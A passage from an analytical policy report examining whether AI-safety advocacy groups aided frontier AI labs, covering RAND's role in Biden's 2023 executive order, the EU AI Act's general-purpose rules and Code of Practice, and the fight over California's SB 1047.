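On 19 April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, emailed a detailed plan for licensing AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He wrote that about 40 congressional staff from both parties had seen it, that it was "not a RAND report", and that recipients should keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said that Alstott wanted secrecy because the plan was unfinished, and that RAND's rules prevent any funder from influencing its conclusions.

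A letter from Senator Ted Cruz to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), sets out what was then known about RAND's part in the order. Days before Biden signed the order, Matheny acknowledged that RAND had helped draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported in December that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which covers safety and security. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee that September. The letter is hostile, and it wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI. But RAND confirmed that it had given drafting advice, and the dispute is over how much it gave.

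Section 4, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters.

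A reporting duty could not shut anyone out as a licence might, and a company about to spend $100 million on training could easily afford it. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, which suggests a training cost of around $100,000, so a university laboratory might well have crossed it. That could have inconvenienced biologists, but it would hardly have protected OpenAI's chatbot business.

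### What the investigations established

The funding, the placements, RAND's help with drafting and several personal ties are documented. For instance, Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy official who recommended the RAND gifts, sat on Anthropic's board at the time of the first story. The claims that the labs benefited, or that anyone meant them to, are inferences.

The inference that RAND acted for Anthropic looks particularly weak. Matheny, RAND's chief executive, who became an Anthropic trustee in September 2023, recommended licensing to Congress and in the *Washington Post*. But Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". OpenAI did want licences, and Open Philanthropy had given it $30 million in 2017, but Alstott was circulating his plan a month before Altman's testimony. Safety researchers are at least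 as likely to have given the idea to OpenAI as to have got it from the company.

The evidence better supports the dependence claim, though not in its crudest form. The October gift to RAND came too late to have paid for much of the drafting, and Matheny's interest in catastrophic risk long predated the 2023 grants. The funder chose people who already agreed with it, but its money still gave one set of views more researchers and more staff in Congress than it would otherwise have had. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, compared the network to the one that former Google executive Eric Schmidt had built in Washington.

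The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show that Matheny, while at the White House, had brought in Benjamin Buchanan from Georgetown's CSET. Buchanan helped design the limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. In his case the government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary, so no donor was paying for his White House work. Buchanan said that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The article conceded that such ties do not show donors dictating anyone's opinions.

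Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that his administration was turning towards the kind of AI oversight it had rejected, and on 2 June he signed a new order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order asks developers to voluntarily give the government 30 days to examine certain new models before other trusted partners receive them. A classified test of hacking ability decides which models it covers. Some of the tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Biden's. An administration that owed Open Philanthropy nothing had arrived at a weaker form of a similar policy, so the funding of RAND cannot be the whole explanation for Biden's order.

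### The AI-ethics critique

Cruz and Andreessen object that safety groups want too many rules. Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, also wanted rules, but for other harms. Raji told Politico that the network's concerns were almost a caricature of reality. She feared that legislators would overlook biased systems, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Venkatasubramanian said that Congress has little patience for technology, so there is a sense that "we get one shot", and a law about hypothetical disasters could use up that chance.

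The AI-ethics critics agreed with the accelerationists on licensing. Raji said that licensing would entrench existing monopolies because only some companies could cope with it. Levine replied that rules for frontier models would burden companies that already have vast resources and spare start-ups building less dangerous systems. Who is right depends on the threshold for requiring a license, as with the 2023 proposals. But Raji would still object to concentrated power even if licensing cost small firms nothing, because she also wants rules for what the large firms already do.

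Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres take the critique further in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). Gebru is a computer scientist who lost her job at Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, and Torres is a philosopher. They trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence, a system able to do almost anything, to a family of ideologies that includes effective altruism and longtermism, and through them to twentieth-century eugenics. They also make the more practical argument that engineers can test a system with a defined purpose, but nobody can properly test one that is supposed to do everything. In their view, promising to make such a system "safe" lets companies avoid responsibility for the harm they do to marginalised people and for the power they accumulate. This critique treats safety researchers and labs as part of the same movement with a shared goal, so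 the labs don't need to buy the researchers' support.

The genealogy explains little about policy, since a reporting rule is good or bad regardless of what its supporters' intellectual ancestors believed. The argument about testing is stronger, and many safety researchers would accept its premise. They usually conclude that developers should slow down or face stricter oversight, a conclusion a lab wouldn't want.

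The complaint had mainstream support. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply published in 2024, argued that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to study catastrophic risks, but it doesn't establish how a legislature should divide its time between those risks and present ones.

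### How safety tests can hold off a law

Yew and Judge give the most exact account of how companies might turn safety work against regulation. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu between technology that helps a firm avoid existing law and efforts to change what the law will be. Their account of safety testing belongs to the second kind, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. A company publishes an "if-then" commitment: if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, the company will add certain protections.
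2. It presents the tests as rigorous science, so that the commitment looks dependable.
3. When legislators consider binding rules, it says that the science of testing is still young. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".
4. Companies and governments therefore pay for research to improve the tests, through grants to academics and government safety institutes.
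5. The research adds to the authority of the tests. Voluntary commitments then look adequate, and a binding law looks premature or unnecessary.

Yew and Judge call this backburning, after the practice of fighting a wildfire with smaller, controlled fires. The company makes a limited concession by testing its models, which leaves less for a law that might have followed to address. They note that Anthropic assured customers in 2023 that its safety policy would not alter current uses of its model Claude, and that Britain's AI Safety Institute often did not publish its test results or whether companies had acted on them.

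AI-ethics critics see a related danger in alignment methods that use one AI system to correct another. Companies praise these methods for needing little human input, which draws attention away from the low-paid workers who still label data and check outputs. It may also make it less clear who is liable when something goes wrong.

The AI Now Institute makes a similar point about the agreements that the US AI Safety Institute signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It sees them as a sign that the government had accepted industry-centred expertise as its guide, although much of the industry fought even a narrow California bill that year. The agreements were limited. The Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover all frontier companies.

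A company could honestly hold the positions in both steps 2 and 3, although they look contradictory, because a test may be good evidence about one ability while the field as a whole is immature. Yew and Judge describe a plausible mechanism and quote companies making each of the arguments it requires. They do not show that any legislature dropped a bill because of a voluntary commitment, and they do not claim that the tests are useless or that companies design them in bad faith.

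The mechanism is more a criticism of labs than of safety groups, but it partly applies to the groups too. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, wrote one of the main defences of if-then commitments, and safety groups have helped to develop the tests. Safety groups help the labs if they treat voluntary commitments as sufficient, which is what Yew and Judge fear, but they work against the mechanism if they campaign to make those commitments compulsory. Yew and Judge have links to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research centre, so suspicion of the labs' safety work isn't confined to the ethics camp.

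The mechanism also doesn't depend on talk of catastrophe. About half of Yew and Judge's paper is about privacy and fairness. In 2021, for example, Google told the European Commission that privacy-protecting methods would make it hard to show compliance with proposed rules on training data. Yew and Judge also cite earlier research arguing that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" around 2018 to keep regulation voluntary. If companies can also use the language of present harms in this way, replacing a focus on catastrophe with a focus on present harms would not stop them.

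### Whether catastrophe crowds out other harms

The best evidence on public opinion goes against the claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered survey experiments in which a total of 10,800 participants saw news headlines about AI. The headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Respondents were much more concerned about immediate risks than catastrophic ones.

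This refutes the simplest version of the claim, in which a person has a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. However, reading a few headlines is very different from years of lobbying, and a committee with time for only one bill has to choose between issues, while a survey respondent does not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

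The AI-ethics camp had less money but was not severely underfunded. Two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest. Nobody knows whether they would have committed more if extinction risk had received less attention.

Discrimination shows little sign of disappearing as a topic of technical research. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) ran keyword searches on the documentation of seven leading model families and on papers from major AI conferences from 2022 to 2025. Discrimination and hate speech was one of the two most studied areas of AI safety at the conferences, well ahead of malicious uses such as weapons and hacking. The neglected topics were also present harms. Only 10 of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025 dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental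 health, and none dealt with people losing skills through reliance on AI.

Their explanation is closer to Yew and Judge's than to Raji's. They suggest that companies work on harms that are easy to detect, already covered by law, and off-putting to customers, and that academics follow the companies' lead. Getting users to rely on a chatbot less would cost its maker money. If that is right, commercial incentives crowd out work on harms like overreliance, with or without help from people worried about extinction. However, the study did not cover jobs or market power, which are central to the ethics critique.

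RAND, a think tank with catastrophic-risk funding, helped to write the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), but the order still addressed present harms. Its opening names fraud, discrimination, displaced workers and stifled competition alongside national security. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, also lists privacy among the order's aims. When Trump repealed the order, the Center for American Progress' *CAP’s Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order* defended it partly because it had guided agencies on people's safety and rights. Critics could fairly reply that section 4 imposed duties on companies, while the order dealt with discrimination mostly by instructing federal agencies.

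Legislators also kept passing laws about present harms. In May 2024 Colorado adopted a law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, though it later postponed the start date. Illinois restricted discriminatory uses of AI by employers that August. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including ones made with AI. Congress never passed the licensing law that Raji and Venkatasubramanian feared would take the place of such measures.

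Events after the repeal are more favourable to the framing claim. Trump's 2026 order revived government testing of advanced models, but its tasks concern cybersecurity, and none deals with discrimination or workers. The order brought back only what fits under national security. An administration hostile to civil-rights rules for AI would probably have left them out anyway, but a decade of arguing that AI is above all a security problem may have made the omission easier.

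Safety groups and their allies reply that the two agendas need not compete. Hiday said that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside AI's other effects. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, an article in an AI newsletter, argued that both camps face the same opponent, the technology industry's lobbyists, citing Meta's roughly thirty. The two camps also often want government to have the same powers, such as access to models, outside testing and the right to demand documents. The proposed Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, for example, would require developers to evaluate certain systems before anyone uses them, which safety groups also commonly demand.

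The concerns of AI safety and AI ethics overlap, but legislators can easily lose that overlap when they decide which systems a law covers. An inspector with access to a model could check it for racial bias and also check whether it helps people make pathogens. But if the law covers only models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the inspector would never see most of the software that employers use to sort job applications.

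## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act began as a law about uses of AI. The 2021 proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, banned a few uses, imposed strict duties on "high-risk" ones in fields like hiring and policing, and left most other AI alone. It had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which one company trains and many others build into their products. From 2022, safety groups campaigned to put duties on the companies that train these models. The largest of those companies wanted the duties to fall on the firms that use the models.

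### What the safety groups and the companies wanted

Six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) warned that if the law exempted developers, a small European firm building on an American model would have to make the whole system comply without understanding how the model worked. The institute wanted developers to assess foreseeable misuse and have an independent body examine each system before sale. Ten civil society organisations, including the digital-rights groups Access Now and European Digital Rights, also asked for duties on developers in a letter reproduced in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022). In April 2023 the AI Now Institute and several AI-ethics researchers, including Timnit Gebru, argued against exempting general-purpose AI. The AI-safety and AI-ethics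 camps were quarrelling in Washington, but they wanted much the same thing from the EU.

In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page white paper, which Time magazine later obtained through a freedom of information request. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that the company argued that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system in itself. The company asked legislators to scrap an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. It also wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions.

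The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and included an exemption close to the one OpenAI wanted. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on developers, so OpenAI's paper may not fully explain the outcome. OpenAI told Time that it had written the paper at policymakers' request and supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

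Eight months after sending the paper, Altman asked the US Senate for AI licensing rules. The two requests are compatible, although they look hypocritical together, because neither would have put strict duties on the models OpenAI was then selling.

The evidence here counts against the agency claim, since the Future of Life Institute spent 2022 and 2023 asking for duties that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were lobbying to avoid. But its proposals could still have hurt small developers. *AI Act Trilogue* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023), the institute's position paper for the final negotiations, proposed the same duties for every general-purpose system, including open-source ones. It argued that almost all the developers were large multinationals that could absorb the cost. One exception was Mistral, a Paris start-up with about 20 employees that had just raised €105 million to develop such systems. Under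 the institute's proposal, it would have needed an outside assessment on the same terms as Google.

Brakel and Uuk also wanted developers to monitor how customers used a system throughout its life, and to withdraw access if necessary. They noted that OpenAI and Microsoft already favoured such checks. The proposal fits the effect claim well, because sincere campaigners and two incumbents supported a duty that open-weight competitors could not perform. The final Act did not include this duty.

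Another think tank, The Future Society, proposed rules that were better for small developers. Its *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) proposed three tiers, with the full set of duties only for about ten providers of cutting-edge models and the fewest duties for more than 400 providers of generative AI systems. The computing power used in training would roughly divide the tiers until someone found a better measure.

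Google objected to that line in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), arguing that a small model could be more dangerous than a large one. It preferred to classify models by their performance in tests. It also opposed mandatory external testing and wanted the Commission to write a code of practice with industry and AI experts. Google was right that computing power is a crude measure of risk. But it cited Mistral's first model as an example of surprising performance at a small size, so a threshold based on performance could have covered Mistral sooner than one based on computing power.

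Microsoft, by contrast, accepted rules for the most capable models only, and wanted to remove references to independent experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, published these positions and a count of meetings in its investigation *Byte by byte* (2023). Senior Commission officials reported 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, twelve with civil society and one with academics. In its paper, Google rejected a tier for general-purpose systems "at scale" and argued only for lighter rules on advanced models, although Corporate Europe Observatory says Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models.

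### Mistral and the "European champion"

In November 2023, weeks before the last round of negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, another name for general-purpose models. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) reported that they proposed codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, traced the change to two start-ups, France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, which the French and German governments hoped would compete with American companies.

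Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared a model to a programming language. Governments ban malware, he wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2023), but they do not regulate the C language, even though someone might write malware in it. Mistral's main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been President Macron's digital minister until 2022. He said the proposed rules would in effect prohibit European language models from emerging. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, argued publicly with O and said that former officeholders should stay out of politics related to their old portfolios.

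O had a financial interest in the outcome. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) noted that as a minister he had said "we need more regulation", and that his shares in Mistral had reportedly earned him €23 million. It also found that Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. The argument that the safety groups' proposals would crush open source and European challengers therefore came partly from companies that stood to gain by defeating them, though it was a fair objection to the Future of Life Institute's version.

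Mistral's later conduct damaged the argument more than its lobbying had. In February 2024 it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and would distribute a new Mistral model. Sifted's *Mistral's deal with Microsoft is causing controversy* (2024) pointed out that the model was not open. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. People involved in the negotiations had noticed the American companies lobbying less towards the end, when Mistral was making similar arguments. This evidence suggests but does not prove that Mistral was a front, because a start-up that trains large models needs a cloud provider anyway.

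### What the Act requires and who gained

The Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. It was closer to The Future Society's tiers than to the self-regulation that the three governments had proposed.

| Models covered | Main duties | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| All general-purpose models | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data | Firms that build on the models and, to some extent, authors and publishers |
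| Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | The above, plus testing, reducing "systemic" risks, cybersecurity and reporting serious incidents | Developers below the threshold, then including Mistral |
| Models below the threshold under a free and open-source licence | Only the copyright policy and the training-data summary | Open-source developers, again including Mistral |

Verfassungsblog (2023) called the minimum duties "a tiger too toothless". According to the same article, only GPT-4, and perhaps Gemini and one or two other models, had crossed the higher threshold. The heaviest duties therefore fell on the leading American labs and spared their smaller competitors, the reverse of what the effect claim predicts. Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable".

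The threshold may not protect small developers for long. It is a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order, and reaching it took about $10 million of computing at 2023 prices. A start-up with Mistral's funding could soon cross it, and an open licence gives no exemption from the heavier duties. The Commission can raise the threshold, so small developers depend on the Commission to do so as the technology advances.

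### The Code of Practice

The Act left most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. Safety researchers had real influence on the text. Yoshua Bengio chaired the working group on technical measures to reduce risk, and Markus Anderljung, first author of the 2023 licensing paper, was a vice-chair of the governance group.

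The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. The European Commission offers signatories less paperwork and says it will focus on whether they follow the Code. Euronews (2025) counted 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Anthropic also signed. Meta refused, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", but the Act still binds it. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025) reported that CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, complained of a "disproportionate burden". But AI, Data and Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, recommending the Code to companies as "aligned with their needs".

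The safety chapter's basic design closely resembles the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published, since it relies on the same kind of if-then commitments. A civil society letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) cited similar documents from Amazon, Cohere, Meta and xAI. Every signatory must examine the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which also overlap heavily with the risks on the companies' lists.

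The Code goes beyond these frameworks by making developers accountable to outsiders. A signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, report serious incidents by set deadlines, and in most cases let independent evaluators test the model. Safety groups had wanted roughly these requirements, which go against the mechanism Yew and Judge describe, in which voluntary commitments hold off a law. Companies that already had a framework still had an advantage, because they had less to change than a newcomer crossing the threshold.

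xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety chapter. Someone at a non-profit who took part in the drafting said that companies had resisted external evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Both facts support one premise of the framing claim, that some companies mind safety rules less than the rules that might take their place.

### Who had access to the drafters

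In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and a German group, LobbyControl, accused the Commission of giving model providers privileged access. Their report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, found that the providers had their own workshops with the chairs of the working groups. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations took part only in larger meetings, where they submitted questions in advance through an app and could react to speakers with emojis. Civil society got one workshop of its own, after the third draft. Google, however, had complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered developers.

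Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity through the same channels. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported both the accusation and this reply. The reply is hard to reconcile with the workshops held only for providers. There was still a case for those workshops, because the drafters needed to know what companies could do. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society.

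People from safety groups were among the critics. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told the investigators that the Commission's business-friendly approach was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech". In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) objected in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was again giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting ended. Oueslati worked at The Future Society.

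The two watchdogs also complained to the European Ombudsman about the contractors that helped the AI Office run the process (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Two were consultancies. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. The third, the Centre for European Policy Studies, is a general policy think tank whose corporate members include Google, Meta and Microsoft. Members pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the watchdogs that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. This is the closest the European case comes to the dependence claim, but none of the three contractors is a safety group.

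The report's most important finding is that Google and Microsoft, in identical wording, asked the drafters to make it optional for companies to consider the risk of "large-scale, illegal discrimination", and that the third draft did so. According to ANSA (2025), members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen to express "grave concern" that the drafts were narrowing the law.

Corporate Europe Observatory argued in 2023 that talk of existential risk helped AI companies by winning them political access and distracting from present harms. The Code partly supports this, since its requirements on catastrophic risks stayed mandatory while those on discrimination did not. But Google and Microsoft asked for that change, whereas the Future of Life Institute had cited anti-Muslim bias in language models as a reason to regulate them.

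### Enforcement and delay

The Commission gained the power to enforce the general-purpose rules on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can now demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For companies with less than €500 million in turnover, the maximum is €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is. The Commission need not impose the maximum. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

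The AI Office, which has a contract with the evaluator METR, has begun gently. The European Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reported that Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate, so the office may not be able to do much more.

Meanwhile, a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus has postponed the rules for high-risk uses. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. From 2 December 2026, the package also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, so legislators were still paying some attention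 to present harms.

The duties on frontier models are in force, while those on hiring software are still a year away. AI-ethics critics had feared these priorities, but safety groups do not seem to have caused them. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl blame lobbying by large technology companies for the wider deregulation plan, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*.

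## California's SB 1047

The EU's duties on frontier models survived the companies' lobbying. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which was aimed at similar risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. A safety group had helped write the bill, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Supporters have since cited the episode as proof that safety groups don't work for the labs.

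### What the final bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024 and amended it several times. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

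From 2027, a state agency could have changed the thresholds for the number of operations, but the dollar thresholds were written into the statute and would have risen with inflation. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), legislators added the cost condition because computing gets cheaper, and a threshold based on operations alone would eventually have caught smaller companies. Ball warns about this drift. A model that cost $20 million to train would have stayed outside SB 1047, however many operations it used, unless the legislature lowered the dollar threshold.

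Under the bill, before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a "safety and security protocol". The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and when it would order a shutdown, but the developer chose most of the details. The developer also had to publish a redacted copy. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. From 2026, it also had to hire an outside auditor every year. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

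The bill defined critical harm as one of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity

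Harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere did not count.

The bill held developers to "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law, which means taking the precautions a sensible person would take in the same position. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's computing cost, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model with a computing cost of $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also sue for damages, or ask a court for an injunction before any harm occurred.

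### Who sponsored it

In California, an outside group can "sponsor" a bill, which usually means it helps write the bill and campaigns for it. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, names three sponsors of SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

The Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* describes the fund as a co-author of the bill. Gorrell (2024), in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, quotes the fund's senior policy counsel saying that the centre set up the fund "partially" because Wiener had contacted them and they wanted a vehicle for "more direct policy work".

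The other two sponsors were outside the catastrophic-risk camp or on its edge. Encode Justice organises young people against harms from AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that told the story from the supporters' side, the idea for CalCompute came from Economic Security California Action, a progressive group. CalCompute would have been a public computing cluster, giving start-ups and academics an alternative to the big cloud companies. Its inclusion suggests that the bill was not meant to protect incumbents, although the legislature had not yet funded it.

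### Where the companies stood

OpenAI, Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz explained their positions on the bill in long letters. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes the letters from Google, Meta and the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* includes more of Meta's letter. Astral Codex Ten reports that Elon Musk and his AI company, xAI, supported the bill.

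| Company | Position | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed (letter of 21 August 2024) | Frontier models are a matter of national security, so the federal government should regulate them |
| Google | Opposed | California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI |
| Meta | Opposed (letter of June 2024) | The required tests don't exist yet, and open-source developers would face "unrealistic obligations" |
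| Anthropic | "Support if amended" (23 July), then a cautiously favourable letter (21 August) | The law should punish companies for catastrophes and leave the choice of precautions to them |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed (letter of 2 August) | The thresholds would soon catch start-ups, and the costs would favour big technology companies |
| Y Combinator and more than 130 founders | Opposed | The language was vague and could "kill California tech" |
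| Elon Musk and xAI | Supported | Musk had long worried about AI risk |

A Reuters report carried by ThePrint attributes the complaint about an unfavourable jurisdiction to Meta instead of Google. Both companies objected, so the mix-up doesn't affect the tally.

OpenAI (2024) wrote that it shared the aim of developing frontier models safely, but a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation. The licensing agency that Altman requested in his 2023 testimony would also have been federal, so the letter does not contradict him. But California was about to pass an AI safety law, and Congress was nowhere near passing one. Wiener told Obsolete that he too would prefer "one strong federal law". When he wrote California's net neutrality law, telecoms companies had made the same argument to him while blocking a federal rule in Congress.

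OpenAI's letter is some evidence against the framing claim. In it, OpenAI suggested that states pass targeted laws on problems such as bias in hiring and deepfakes. If the company had been using talk of catastrophe to steer legislators away from present harms, it probably wouldn't have proposed laws on those harms as an alternative to a catastrophe bill. But OpenAI risked little by suggesting this, because a law on deepfakes threatens it much less than liability for a disaster, and its examples did not include copyright.

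Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the moat argument in a letter, writing that large companies have "armies of lawyers" while start-ups would need expensive outside counsel, which would handicap them "to the benefit of big tech". The firm also wrote that "nearly every major developer and investor in the AI ecosystem" had objected to the bill. Both statements can be true if the major developers stood to lose less than the start-ups. But the letter offers poor evidence that the bill would cover start-ups.

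The firm pointed out that many AI start-ups, including some it had invested in, had raised well over $100 million. That money funds a whole company, while the bill counted the cost of computing for a single model, and a company that can spend $100 million on one training run can also afford legal advice. In its letter, the firm also named three existing models that exceeded 3 × 10²⁵ operations and predicted that the number of models covered would at least triple within a year. It misread the bill, because the threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ applied to the fine-tuning of a model that was already covered, and Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained those three models from scratch.

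Andreessen Horowitz had a better point about fine-tuning itself, because the version of the bill it criticized set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. Even so, if 10²⁶ operations cost about $100 million, as the 2023 licensing paper estimated, fine-tuning with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost about $30 million, which few start-ups spend on adapting someone else's model.

Y Combinator promoted the claim that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". At the time, the bill required developers to certify documents under penalty of perjury. But as Brookings explains, perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake about a model's dangers would not have qualified. Wiener dropped the perjury provision anyway. Fortune (2024) reported that he complained in a public letter of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" by Y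 Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz.

### What Anthropic wanted, and what it got

Anthropic withheld its support for SB 1047 in July 2024 and gave the amended bill a lukewarm endorsement in August, so the later accounts that say it opposed the bill, and those that say it supported it, are not quite right. In July, Anthropic (2024) told a committee chair that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form" and listed the changes it wanted. It promised support if the legislature made all of them, and said it "may or may not" support the bill if the legislature made only some. The legislature made some of them. In August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version was "halfway between" the original and what it had proposed, and that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, although "we are not certain of this". It did not ask him to sign the bill, but it never asked anyone to reject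 it outright either.

The July letter can be checked against the final text.

| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Done, but an existing agency and a new nine-member board took over some of its work |
| Limit enforcement before any harm occurs | Mostly done, but the attorney general could still seek an injunction |
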